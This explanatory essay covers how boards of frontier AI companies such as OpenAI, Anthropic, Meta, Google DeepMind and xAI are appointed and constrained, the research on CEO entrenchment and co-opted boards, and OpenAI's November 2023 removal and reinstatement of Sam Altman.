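# Boards of Frontier AI Companies and the Power of Incumbent Leaders

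## What a company board does and who appoints it

A board of directors is the group with final legal authority over a company. Usually the shareholders, who own the company, elect the directors, and the directors appoint a chief executive, who runs the business with a staff of managers. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI models, also answer to boards. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Meta (which owns Facebook) each have their own board. Google DeepMind answers to the board of its parent, Alphabet, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, answers to the board of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

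A board matters most when its members and the company's leaders want different things. An incumbent leader is a sitting chief executive, founder or director whose position such a disagreement could strengthen or end. Incumbents often have advantages over the people whose job is to supervise them.

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so it makes sense to start with Delaware's rules. These are also fairly typical, since every US state has an equivalent of Delaware's central provision on boards, according to a law text on Open Casebook.

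### What directors decide and what they leave to managers

Under that provision, section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the law or the corporation's charter provides otherwise. Shareholders have no right to run the business themselves. The words "under the direction of" allow a board to hand nearly all the daily work to managers, and the board of a large company has little choice but to do so.

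Directors keep a short list of large decisions for themselves. In the traditional division of labour described in the law text *Functions And Powers Of Directors*, the board appoints the chief executive and other officers, sets corporate policy and oversees the officers' work, while shareholders must approve fundamental changes such as amendments to the charter. Delaware law leaves the choice of officers to the board or to the company's bylaws, its internal rules. As a rule, then, the people who appoint a chief executive can also dismiss one, and this takes only a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum. Directors also approve the largest transactions, such as a merger or a big round of financing, and may have a committee of directors negotiate them. On risk, their role is mostly to check that managers have a working system for finding and limiting the company's main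 dangers.

Managers make the decisions that boards do not, and at AI companies these can include the one outsiders care about most, whether a new model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides this. A group of staff assesses the dangers and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides. A committee of directors can still halt the release. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on such a question. Neither arrangement is unusual for a company, since part-time directors cannot vet every product. But both mean that a board influences most releases indirectly, by choosing the person who decides.

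Many directors of frontier AI companies serve part-time. Anthropic announced that the trust that elects most of its directors had chosen Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The OpenAI Foundation announced two directors who run banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. People with jobs like these learn about the AI company largely from its managers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, and few people would serve without that protection. But this reliance makes the chief executive a main source of the board's evidence about the chief executive's own performance.

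### How directors win and lose their seats

Shareholders vote for directors at an annual meeting. If a company fails to hold one, any shareholder or director can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, to order one. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, the candidates with the most votes win, even with less than half, unless the company requires more. The board usually nominates exactly as many candidates as there are seats, in which case a single vote in favour is enough to elect each of them. Shareholders who want a different board have to nominate rival candidates or vote the sitting directors out.

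Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without cause (misconduct or something close to it). Some companies stagger their directors' terms so that only a third of the seats come up for election each year. There, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise, and someone who buys most of the shares may have to wait through two annual meetings to gain a majority of the board. A charter can also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's trust gets its power over the board from such a class.

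Votes need not match ownership either. Each share carries one vote by default, but a company's charter can give some shares more votes and others fewer or none. This is called a dual-class share structure, and companies usually adopt it to keep founders in control. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds shares with ten votes each, while the shares that the public buys carry one. If a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and all other shares carry one vote, the founder has 100 votes for every 90 that everyone else has, which is enough to win any simple majority vote.

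Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this arrangement with those of other founder-led companies. Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google owned about 13.4%, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Their shares carry no vote on general matters.

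Stock exchanges treat a listed company as controlled if one holder or group has more than half the votes for its directors, and they excuse controlled companies from some rules, including the one that most directors be independent. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, and a company owned by its seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

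Under exchange rules, an independent director has no job at the company and no material business tie to it. In *Our structure*, for example, OpenAI counts its chair, Bret Taylor, as independent and lists Altman separately as chief executive. The board itself usually decides who qualifies, which is a weakness. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), advocates who had opposed OpenAI's original plans objected that the company treated some directors as independent even though they had dealings with it through other organisations. The label reliably excludes employees, but it is weaker evidence that a director has no other ties to the company.

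### The agency problem

These arrangements exist because those who run a company may use it for ends that its owners would not endorse or that conflict with its mission. Economists and lawyers call this the agency problem. The practice guide *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes shareholders as entrusting their capital, which is at risk, to directors who act as their agents. The directors then delegate most of the work to a chief executive, so the same problem arises between the board and the chief executive.

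Even a well-meaning chief executive can waste the owners' money. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of a company and wants to spend $100 million on a project that will earn nothing but will make the chief executive famous. The owners together lose $100 million, but the chief executive bears only $1 million of that and keeps all the fame. An honest chief executive could still approve the project by being a bit too hopeful about it. Small shareholders have little reason to investigate, because anyone who does bears the full cost and receives only a small share of the benefit. A board is supposed to monitor the chief executive on behalf of all the shareholders.

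Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty to the company and those it serves. Care means making decisions with proper information, and loyalty means putting the company's interests before one's own. A director who secretly owns a supplier and votes to give it a contract, for example, breaches the duty of loyalty. But Delaware law shields such a deal from challenge if the director discloses the material facts and a majority of the directors without a stake approve it in good faith and with reasonable care.

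*The Delaware Way*, an official State of Delaware guide, describes the state's approach as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Under this "business judgment rule", a judge will not normally punish such directors because their decision turned out badly. Fiduciary duty therefore protects against theft and neglect much better than it protects against poor judgement or self-flattery. The remedy for those is to replace the leader, but this fails if the leader is entrenched, meaning able to keep the post even when those entitled to remove them would gain by doing so.

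The problem is harder when the company is meant to serve a mission as well as its owners. Shareholders can judge financial performance by the accounts and the share price, but no comparable figure shows whether a company is benefiting humanity, so a leader who drifts from the mission can still sincerely claim to serve it. Financial incentives also favor profit over the mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit and tax law, pointed out to Stokel-Walker that many directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit also sit on the board of the commercial company. In that position, Aprill said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

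### People who hold no shares

Shareholders chose to invest, but if a company releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, the patients had no say in the release and no vote at the annual meeting. A chemical company's directors can also harm the neighbours, and society deals with that mainly through permits, inspections and lawsuits. The argument that AI boards need special attention rests on the scale of the possible effects, and the best evidence of that scale is what the companies themselves say. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A reader who heavily discounts these statements can still conclude that shareholders are a small fraction of the people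 with something to lose.

Ordinary company law gives those people little protection. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may weigh other groups' interests only where this serves the shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company, must instead balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, so its directors may accept lower profits for the sake of safety without having to argue that shareholders will eventually gain.

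*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the first court ruling on what this balancing requires of directors, issued in July 2026. A private PBC needed capital and borrowed it from two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board. A special committee of independent directors negotiated the terms, under which the investors' stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% once the debt converted into shares. Other shareholders sued. In a conventional company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this cannot be the sole aim at a PBC, and dismissed the claims. By statute, a PBC director's balancing decision stands if it is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary,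 sound judgment would approve".

This test is so lenient that directors face little risk from shareholders if they delay a profitable model for safety reasons, and may face only slightly more if they release it after a brief look at the risks.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the affected people whose interests they must weigh, and only shareholders can sue over the balancing. To sue, shareholders must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026, $2 million comes to about 22,500 shares, which a pension fund could easily hold. Someone harmed by the company's product who owns no stock cannot bring such a suit. A company can also give up its public benefit status, and since 2020 Delaware has not required a supermajority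 of shareholders to approve this. In May 2024, xAI dropped the similar status it had in Nevada, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

OpenAI's commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, has a stricter rule for decisions about safety and security. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, reported that Delaware's attorney general let the company restructure on condition that its directors consider only the mission on these issues, not shareholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) places this requirement in the company's charter, which section 141(a) allows to depart from the default. Public officials can hold the company to the agreement. The ordinary PBC test, which requires directors to balance competing interests, applies to all other decisions.

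### Five companies compared

The five companies differ most in who chooses the directors. The table shows each company's arrangements in late 2026. Its entries on removing the chief executive are based on the usual rule that a board can dismiss the officers it appoints.

| Company | Legal form | Who elects the directors | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints all of them | OpenAI Group's board, whose members the Foundation can replace |
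| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1%, elects three | Anthropic's board |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit, part of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; its founders hold ten-vote shares | Alphabet's management, for the head of Google DeepMind; Alphabet's board, for Alphabet's own chief executive |
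| Meta | For-profit, listed | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes | Meta's board, whose members Zuckerberg can vote out |
| xAI | For-profit, part of SpaceX | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk holding most of the votes | In practice nobody without Musk's assent |

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported, a day before Anthropic (2026) announced that its share offering had closed. If all seven directors attend a meeting, the four whom the trust elected can outvote the other three, which under the usual rule is enough to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zuckerberg and Musk face no such majority, because each holds most of the shareholder votes in the company he runs. At OpenAI, no investor or founder has enough votes to choose the board, but the Foundation's power over it is partly circular. Most of the Foundation's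 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they could not remove the whole board without removing themselves.

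## How a chief executive gains power over a board

Most boards can dismiss their chief executive by a simple majority vote, but economists have long doubted that directors use this power as owners would. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) traces this doubt to Adam Smith, who in 1776 expected directors to watch over other people's money less carefully than their own. It also quotes Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who observed in 1932 that managers could "virtually dictate their own successors" because they appointed the committee that gathered shareholders' votes.

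Later theorists tried to explain how this happens. Some studied how a chief executive can make removal so costly that even a loyal board decides against it. Others studied how a chief executive gains influence over who sits on the board and how closely its members monitor the chief executive's work.

### Making removal expensive

Suppose a company is worth 100 under its present leader and would be worth 110 under the best available successor. Changing leaders also causes disruption, as staff leave and projects stall. A board trying to maximize the company's value for its owners should remove the leader only if the disruption costs less than 10. If it costs 5, the company would be worth 105 after the change, so the board removes the leader. If the leader has raised the cost to 25, the company would be worth only 85, so the same board keeps the leader.

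The leader is no better at the job than before, but the company's value could now fall from 100 to 86, through bad decisions or higher pay, and the board would still lose by replacing the leader.

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) models how managers can use the company's own money to make themselves costly to replace. They do this through manager-specific investments, which are investments in assets that are worth more under the present manager than under any replacement. In the paper's example, a railroad has spare cash and a chief executive who is very good at running railroads. Shareholders would do best if the company paid the cash out as dividends. The chief executive upgrades the railroad instead, which makes the company depend more heavily on someone who knows railroads.

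A hypothetical example shows why this is tempting. Suppose the company spends $100 million on new track, which will earn $90 million under the present chief executive and $60 million under a successor. The project loses $10 million, but it also widens the gap between what the company earns under the two people by $30 million. If the chief executive can bargain for half of that increase, they receive $15 million in extra pay. Shareholders lose $25 million in total, of which a chief executive who owns 1% of the shares bears only $250,000.

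In the model, the company's value before it pays the manager is *aB(I) − pI*, where *I* is the amount of investment, *p* is its price, *a* is the manager's ability and *B(I)* is what the investment earns per unit of ability. Each extra unit of investment earns less than the one before, so value peaks where *aB′(I) = p*, when the last unit earns exactly what it costs. The manager's pay, however, rises with the gap *(a − s)B(I)*, where *s* is the successor's lower ability. The cost of the investment doesn't affect this gap, because the company has spent the money whoever is in charge. The gap therefore keeps growing after value has peaked, and a manager with a small shareholding will want to invest past that point.

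An investment protects a manager's position only if it is hard to reverse. Hiring more workers adds little security, since a successor can dismiss them, but a specialised plant that would sell for a fraction of its cost adds a lot. The investment must also be in a business where the manager has an advantage, so a manager whose company has no such business has a reason to buy one. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a chief executive with a marketing background whose company now mostly needs to cut costs. This executive can become useful again by acquiring a firm with well-known brands.

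Directors let these projects through because they know too little to judge them or because they agree with the general strategy. Once the money is spent, the board may well be right to keep the manager. Shleifer and Vishny call this entrenchment, along with the slightly different case in which removal would still benefit the owners but the board fails to act. In the first case, vigilance at the time of dismissal comes too late, so a board has to worry about its dependence on the chief executive years earlier.

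A company can depend on its chief executive because of its people as well as its machinery. Staff often work hard in return for promises that are not in their contracts, such as a future promotion, and they may trust only the current chief executive to keep those promises. Shleifer and Vishny mention Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Ross was among the best-paid chief executives in the United States. Most of OpenAI's staff made a similar threat in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman.

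Personal loyalty could also explain why share prices sometimes jump when an executive dies suddenly, even if shareholders would have been wrong to want that executive fired. A fired executive can take loyal staff and customers to a competitor, but when an executive dies, the company probably inherits many of those relationships and no longer has to pay for them.

Shleifer and Vishny offered a theory and interpreted earlier evidence, but they ran no new test. They admitted that it would be extremely difficult to rule out the simpler explanation that managers build railroads because they like railroads.

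### Bargaining for a friendlier board

Some boards dismiss their chief executives, even though a chief executive who has a say in choosing directors would seem to have good reason to choose weak ones. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explained this with a model in which the board and the chief executive bargain over who fills vacant seats.

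The chief executive first runs the company for a while, and the directors judge the chief executive's ability by the results. The two sides then negotiate over pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. The chief executive wants directors who dislike asking awkward questions, while the existing directors want to stay independent. The outcome depends on how hard the chief executive would be to replace. The board then decides whether to make the effort to learn more about the chief executive's ability, and dismisses the chief executive if what it learns is bad enough. A more independent board makes that effort more often.

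In this account, a chief executive gains power over a board without anyone acting improperly. Directors who have just watched a chief executive perform exceptionally well have good reason to want that person to stay, and they give up some of their independence in return. The danger is that the company's needs or the leader's judgement may change later, when fewer directors are inclined to notice. The theory implies that a board will be weakest just after a run of great success under one leader, and several frontier AI companies are roughly in that position.

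The model makes eight predictions, and by 2003 Hermalin and Weisbach judged that strong evidence supported five of them. Chief executives who perform poorly are more likely to lose their jobs, and this link is stronger when the board is more independent. Companies tend to add independent directors after poor results. A board becomes less independent the longer a chief executive stays. Accounting profits predict dismissals better than share prices do. Hermalin and Weisbach knew of no tests of the other three predictions, including the prediction that a chief executive's pay responds to past performance only when that performance is fairly good.

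In *Pay without Performance* (2004), Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that directors have little reason to negotiate hard over a chief executive's pay, contrary to the conventional theory that boards bargain at arm's length, as a buyer would with a seller. A board seat brings money, prestige and useful contacts, and the surest way to keep one is to stay on the company's list of nominees, which the chief executive can influence. A director who fights over pay saves money that belongs almost entirely to other people, and then has to keep working with the person whose pay was cut.

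On this "managerial power" account, the main limit on pay is outrage. Boards avoid packages that would embarrass them in front of investors and the press, and they prefer kinds of pay that outsiders find hard to see or add up, such as generous pensions and payments on departure. *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2009) cites the book for the point that boards often grant executives a "golden good-bye" after a takeover offer has been made, even though the executives' contracts do not provide for one.

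The two theories differ on where the chief executive's power comes from. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a chief executive gains power by performing well and loses it after bad results. Bebchuk and Fried think much of it comes with the position. If they are right, a chief executive who has influenced the choice of directors should be better paid and less likely to be fired after bad results, regardless of past achievements.

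### Directors who join after the chief executive

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measures this influence by the share of directors who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, whom it calls co-opted. The reasoning is that even when a committee of independent directors picks the candidates, the chief executive usually has some say, and shareholders nearly always elect the company's nominees.

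The sample has about 18,000 yearly observations of US companies in the S&P 1500, a list of large, medium and small listed firms, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors counted as independent, but 47% of all directors were co-opted, and only about a third were both independent and on the board before the chief executive took office. As chief executives stayed longer, the share of independent directors barely changed, but new independent directors gradually replaced the ones who had hired the chief executive.

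Coles and colleagues then asked whether companies behaved differently when more of the board was co-opted. They controlled for company size, the chief executive's time in office and the usual measure of independence, and compared each company with itself over time. The table shows what they found when a board's score was one standard deviation higher, or about three more co-opted directors on a board of ten. The last column gives the results of a separate test of cause and effect.

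| Outcome | Three more co-opted directors out of ten | Test using the 2002 rule change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between poor share returns and dismissal | Weaker by almost two-thirds | Also weaker, but with less certainty |
| Chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year | Also higher, with strong evidence |
| How far the chief executive's wealth depends on the share price | 12% lower, but the difference could be chance | No clear effect |
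| Spending on buildings and equipment | 3% higher than average | Higher, but the difference could be chance |

On a fully co-opted board, the link between poor returns and dismissal almost disappeared. Higher pay could be fair compensation for taking more risk, but chief executives with co-opted boards took no more risk than others, so the two results on pay fit the managerial power account quite well. Board independence, as conventionally measured, was only weakly related to dismissals or lower pay. Independent directors who had joined after the chief executive were associated with weak monitoring, much like co-opted insiders, while those who had joined earlier were associated with stronger monitoring.

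Co-option may not cause any of this. A board that values its chief executive's talents more each year might, for that reason alone, grant higher pay, more forgiveness and more say over appointments. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a rule change from 2002, when the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require that most directors be independent. Companies that fell short added independent directors, all of whom joined after the sitting chief executive. Co-option therefore rose at these companies for reasons that had little to do with the chief executive's performance. Other reforms arrived at the same time, so Coles and colleagues estimated the effect of those reforms from companies that already met the rule and subtracted it.

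The rule change supports the view that the link with pay is causal and, more weakly, that the link with dismissals is too. It also suggests that a reform meant to make boards tougher can, at some companies, increase the share of directors who joined during the current chief executive's tenure.

Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so Coles and colleagues counted every chief executive's departure before the age of 60 as forced. That count must include some who left for better jobs, which weakens the dismissal result in a way no rule change can fix. By this measure, boards forced out a chief executive in only 2.5% of company-years.

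Leaders do lose their jobs, though. Ousters came close to a record in 2025, according to exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025*, which draws on 2,705 departures since 2017 at the 3,000 largest listed US companies.

Most research on co-option concerns money, but *Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility (2025)* examines social responsibility, which is closer to a public mission. It links greater co-option of the board to weaker performance, especially on environmental initiatives and diversity programmes. The link was stronger where chief executives held a lot of power and where companies emphasised short-term pay. Independent directors who predated the chief executive were associated with better performance. These are correlations, and environmental programmes are quite different from the safety of AI models, but the findings suggest that co-option can matter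 for people other than shareholders.

The measure fits some AI companies badly. It assumes that a chief executive influenced every appointment since taking office, so a founder who has always run the company scores close to the maximum. Anthropic's trust elected some of the company's directors, but the measure would count them as co-opted because Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded. Whether they are co-opted depends on how much say Amodei had in the trust's choices, and joining dates don't reveal that.

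### Why independence does not predict performance

If independent directors protect owners, companies with more of them should do better. The increase in independent directors at US companies has been something like a large experiment on this. Gordon (2008) reports that they made up about 20% of large public companies' boards in 1950 and about 75% in 2005, and that the available evidence doesn't convincingly explain the increase.

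In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) looked for a benefit from board independence over a longer period than earlier researchers had. They compared the boards of 934 of the largest US companies in early 1991 with the companies' financial results and growth from 1985 to 1995. They measured independence as the proportion of independent directors minus the proportion of insiders. Companies with more independent boards did not perform better than others. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped them.

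In their 2003 survey, Hermalin and Weisbach list several other studies that found no significant relationship between the share of outside directors and accounting profits. The same was true of Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the value of its assets. Some later research finds a positive link from 2003 to 2007, after the stock exchanges changed their rules, so the older result may not hold in every period.

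Performance also affects who sits on the board, so independent directors may be useful even if companies with more of them do no better. If companies in trouble appoint more independent directors, those directors will be more common where results are poor, which can hide a small benefit from having them. Similarly, if a talented chief executive produces excellent results and then bargains for a friendlier board, friendly boards will appear alongside excellent results even if they do some harm.

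Most companies may also already have roughly the board that suits them. If so, no relationship between board makeup and company performance would show up, and requiring every company to have the same kind of board could make things worse. Hermalin and Weisbach use board size to illustrate the problem. Companies with smaller boards are more profitable. A legal limit on board size might help if small boards cause the higher profits, but it would be useless at best if something else causes both.

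Studying what boards do instead of profits avoids some of these difficulties, and Hermalin and Weisbach found more consistent results there. Smaller boards and boards with more outside directors tend to make different, and arguably better, decisions about acquisitions, pay and replacing the chief executive. This is compatible with finding no link to profits. If a board forces out a chief executive once in several decades, doing it better will not change average profits much, although it could matter a great deal that year.

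Directors who do not owe their seats to the chief executive may be more willing to replace one who is doing badly. The evidence for this is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the broader claim that an AI company with more independent directors will perform better in general, which existing research does not show.

### Rules that protect leaders from shareholders

Directors and managers can also protect themselves together, against shareholders who might want to replace them all. Bebchuk and colleagues studied 24 rules and arrangements of this general kind at US companies and set out to discover which ones matter. They picked six that shareholders had often voted against:

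- staggered boards
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- the same requirement for changes to the charter
- poison pills, which in practice stop a hostile bidder from buying the company's shares while the board objects
- golden parachutes, which pay executives who lose their jobs after a change of control

The entrenchment index gives a company one point for each of six provisions it has. The data came from six surveys between 1990 and 2002, each covering 1,400 to 1,800 companies and more than 90% of the US stock market's value. About half of the companies had three or more of the provisions.

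At each step up the index, companies had lower market values relative to their assets. From 1990 to 2003, an investor who bought equal amounts of every company that scored zero and bet against those that scored five or six would have earned about 7% a year more than standard risk factors explain. The other 18 arrangements had no comparable link with lower value. More than 300 studies had used the index by May 2015, according to Harvard Law School's *More than 300 research papers have applied the Entrenchment Index* (2015).

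Cause and effect are again hard to separate, because managers of a struggling company have the most reason to fear a takeover and so to protect themselves. When Bebchuk and colleagues checked for this, they found that companies that added provisions during the period tended to lose value compared with their own past. They also found that a high score in 1990 predicted a low value in 1998–2002, even after allowing for the company's value in 1990. Both results are consistent with protection doing harm, but Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that they do not establish the direction of causation. Bebchuk's *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, which covers staggered boards alone, also reports lower values and evidence that such boards help to cause them.

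*CLS Blue Sky Blog's What Matters in Governance? (2017)* summarises an article that revisited the index and found new evidence against the earlier results. It also disputes the wider idea that good governance simply means stronger shareholder rights.

The index is a poor guide to the largest AI companies, whoever is right about ordinary ones. Bebchuk and colleagues left out companies with dual-class shares, which Meta and Alphabet have, because a founder with enough votes hardly needs any other protection. They also found that only one of the 15 companies worth more than $100 billion in 2002 had more than three of the provisions. No company of that size had ever faced a hostile bid or a contested board election, so their managers had little to fear from either. At such companies, the threat to a leader's job comes mainly from the board itself, which the index does not measure.

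### The case for protecting leaders

Making a chief executive easy to remove also has drawbacks. Suppose a project would cost a company 10 this year and bring in 30 five years from now. This year's accounts would show only the cost, which can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from waste. A chief executive who expects to lose the job after one bad year has good reason to skip the project, even though the owners would gain from it. Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge this argument from the theoretical literature, as well as the argument that protected managers can hold out for a higher price when someone wants to buy the company.

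Protection might even reduce the self-serving investment that Shleifer and Vishny describe, because a chief executive who feels secure, or who would leave with generous severance pay, has less need to become irreplaceable. They list such protection among the possible remedies, and it gives shareholders a reason to accept golden parachutes that look wasteful. *Managerial Entrenchment, Reputation Building and the Optimality of Short-Term Projects* presents a model in which managers use short-term projects to entrench themselves and long-term ones to build a reputation. If managers behave this way, making them more anxious about their jobs could lead them to choose more short-term projects.

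The argument applies to AI safety. When a company delays a model for more testing, the lost revenue is obvious within weeks, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. Impatient investors could well punish the leader who ordered the delay. But protection from investors would also cover a leader who cut testing short to release the model sooner. Its value depends on the leader's judgement and motives, which a board is supposed to keep checking.

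The evidence on long-term investment is inconclusive. Coles and colleagues found somewhat higher capital spending under co-opted boards but could not tell whether it served shareholders. Other researchers have linked such boards both to more spending on research and development and to overspending on inefficient research projects.

The argument about long-term projects mostly concerns impatient investors, and supports giving directors some protection from them. It is a much weaker reason to protect a chief executive from the directors, who can ask for the details of a project and find out why profits fell. Anthropic's trust, for example, gives most of the company's directors some protection from investors but leaves them free to dismiss Amodei.

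## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed the following Tuesday to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Altman could not vote the directors out, and a later review found that they had acted within their powers. OpenAI's staff, its investors and its largest partner, Microsoft, protected him.

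Much of the public evidence comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April and May 2026. Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman of betraying its nonprofit mission. He lost, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but most of the main participants gave sworn accounts of what had happened two and a half years earlier. Some had interests of their own. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, now runs another AI company. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist in 2023, still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified. The text messages that lawyers entered as exhibits are better evidence of what people thought at the time.

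### What the directors had heard

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the commercial business, had six members in early November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman, worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They held no equity in the company, according to OpenAI (2023).

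Three other directors had left earlier, and nobody had replaced them. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove a director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or warning. With six directors instead of nine, that took four signatures rather than five. The three independent directors therefore needed one of the insiders, and Sutskever joined them.

Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The resulting document was 52 pages long, and he had discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that, by some accounts, Murati supplied much of the material, including screenshots. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever raised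 his concerns. She said the directors acted on a pattern of behaviour involving "honesty and candor", not on any one action, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial.

Several of the directors' examples concerned the board itself. Toner said she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed". McCauley testified about a pattern of Altman misleading directors, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In one case, Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted to remove Toner, who had published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI. The directors were also worried about how OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India.

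Murati made the most specific allegation, testifying that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men (*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*). Her testimony is good evidence that the accounts differed, but it cannot settle whether Altman lied or misunderstood.

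Murati also described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Bensinger and Babu, 2026). *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she replied "Not always" when asked whether he had been honest with her by the autumn of 2023.

One exhibit shows that some of these complaints were much older than the trial. In a list of criticisms that she wrote in September 2022 and apparently shared with Altman, Murati complained that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn". But she testified that her concerns were "completely management related". Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

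### From the vote to the return

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman by video call around noon on Friday, with five to ten minutes' notice, and announced the decision soon afterwards. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Fortune (2023) reported that the directors had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers resigned too.

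By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the board was discussing it. The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. Toner testified that during these days they also discussed, as an alternative, merging with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, which she had thought "an option worth considering" (Lopatto, 2026). Amodei turned it down.

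On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, was now trying to bring him back. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting on Sunday evening. When he asked whether things looked good or bad, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors had explained to her why he could not be chief executive. Altman asked why, then, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

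The directors stood by their decision in a statement that Sunday, writing that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They then appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had signed the order removing Altman four days earlier, also signed. Early that morning, Murati had texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

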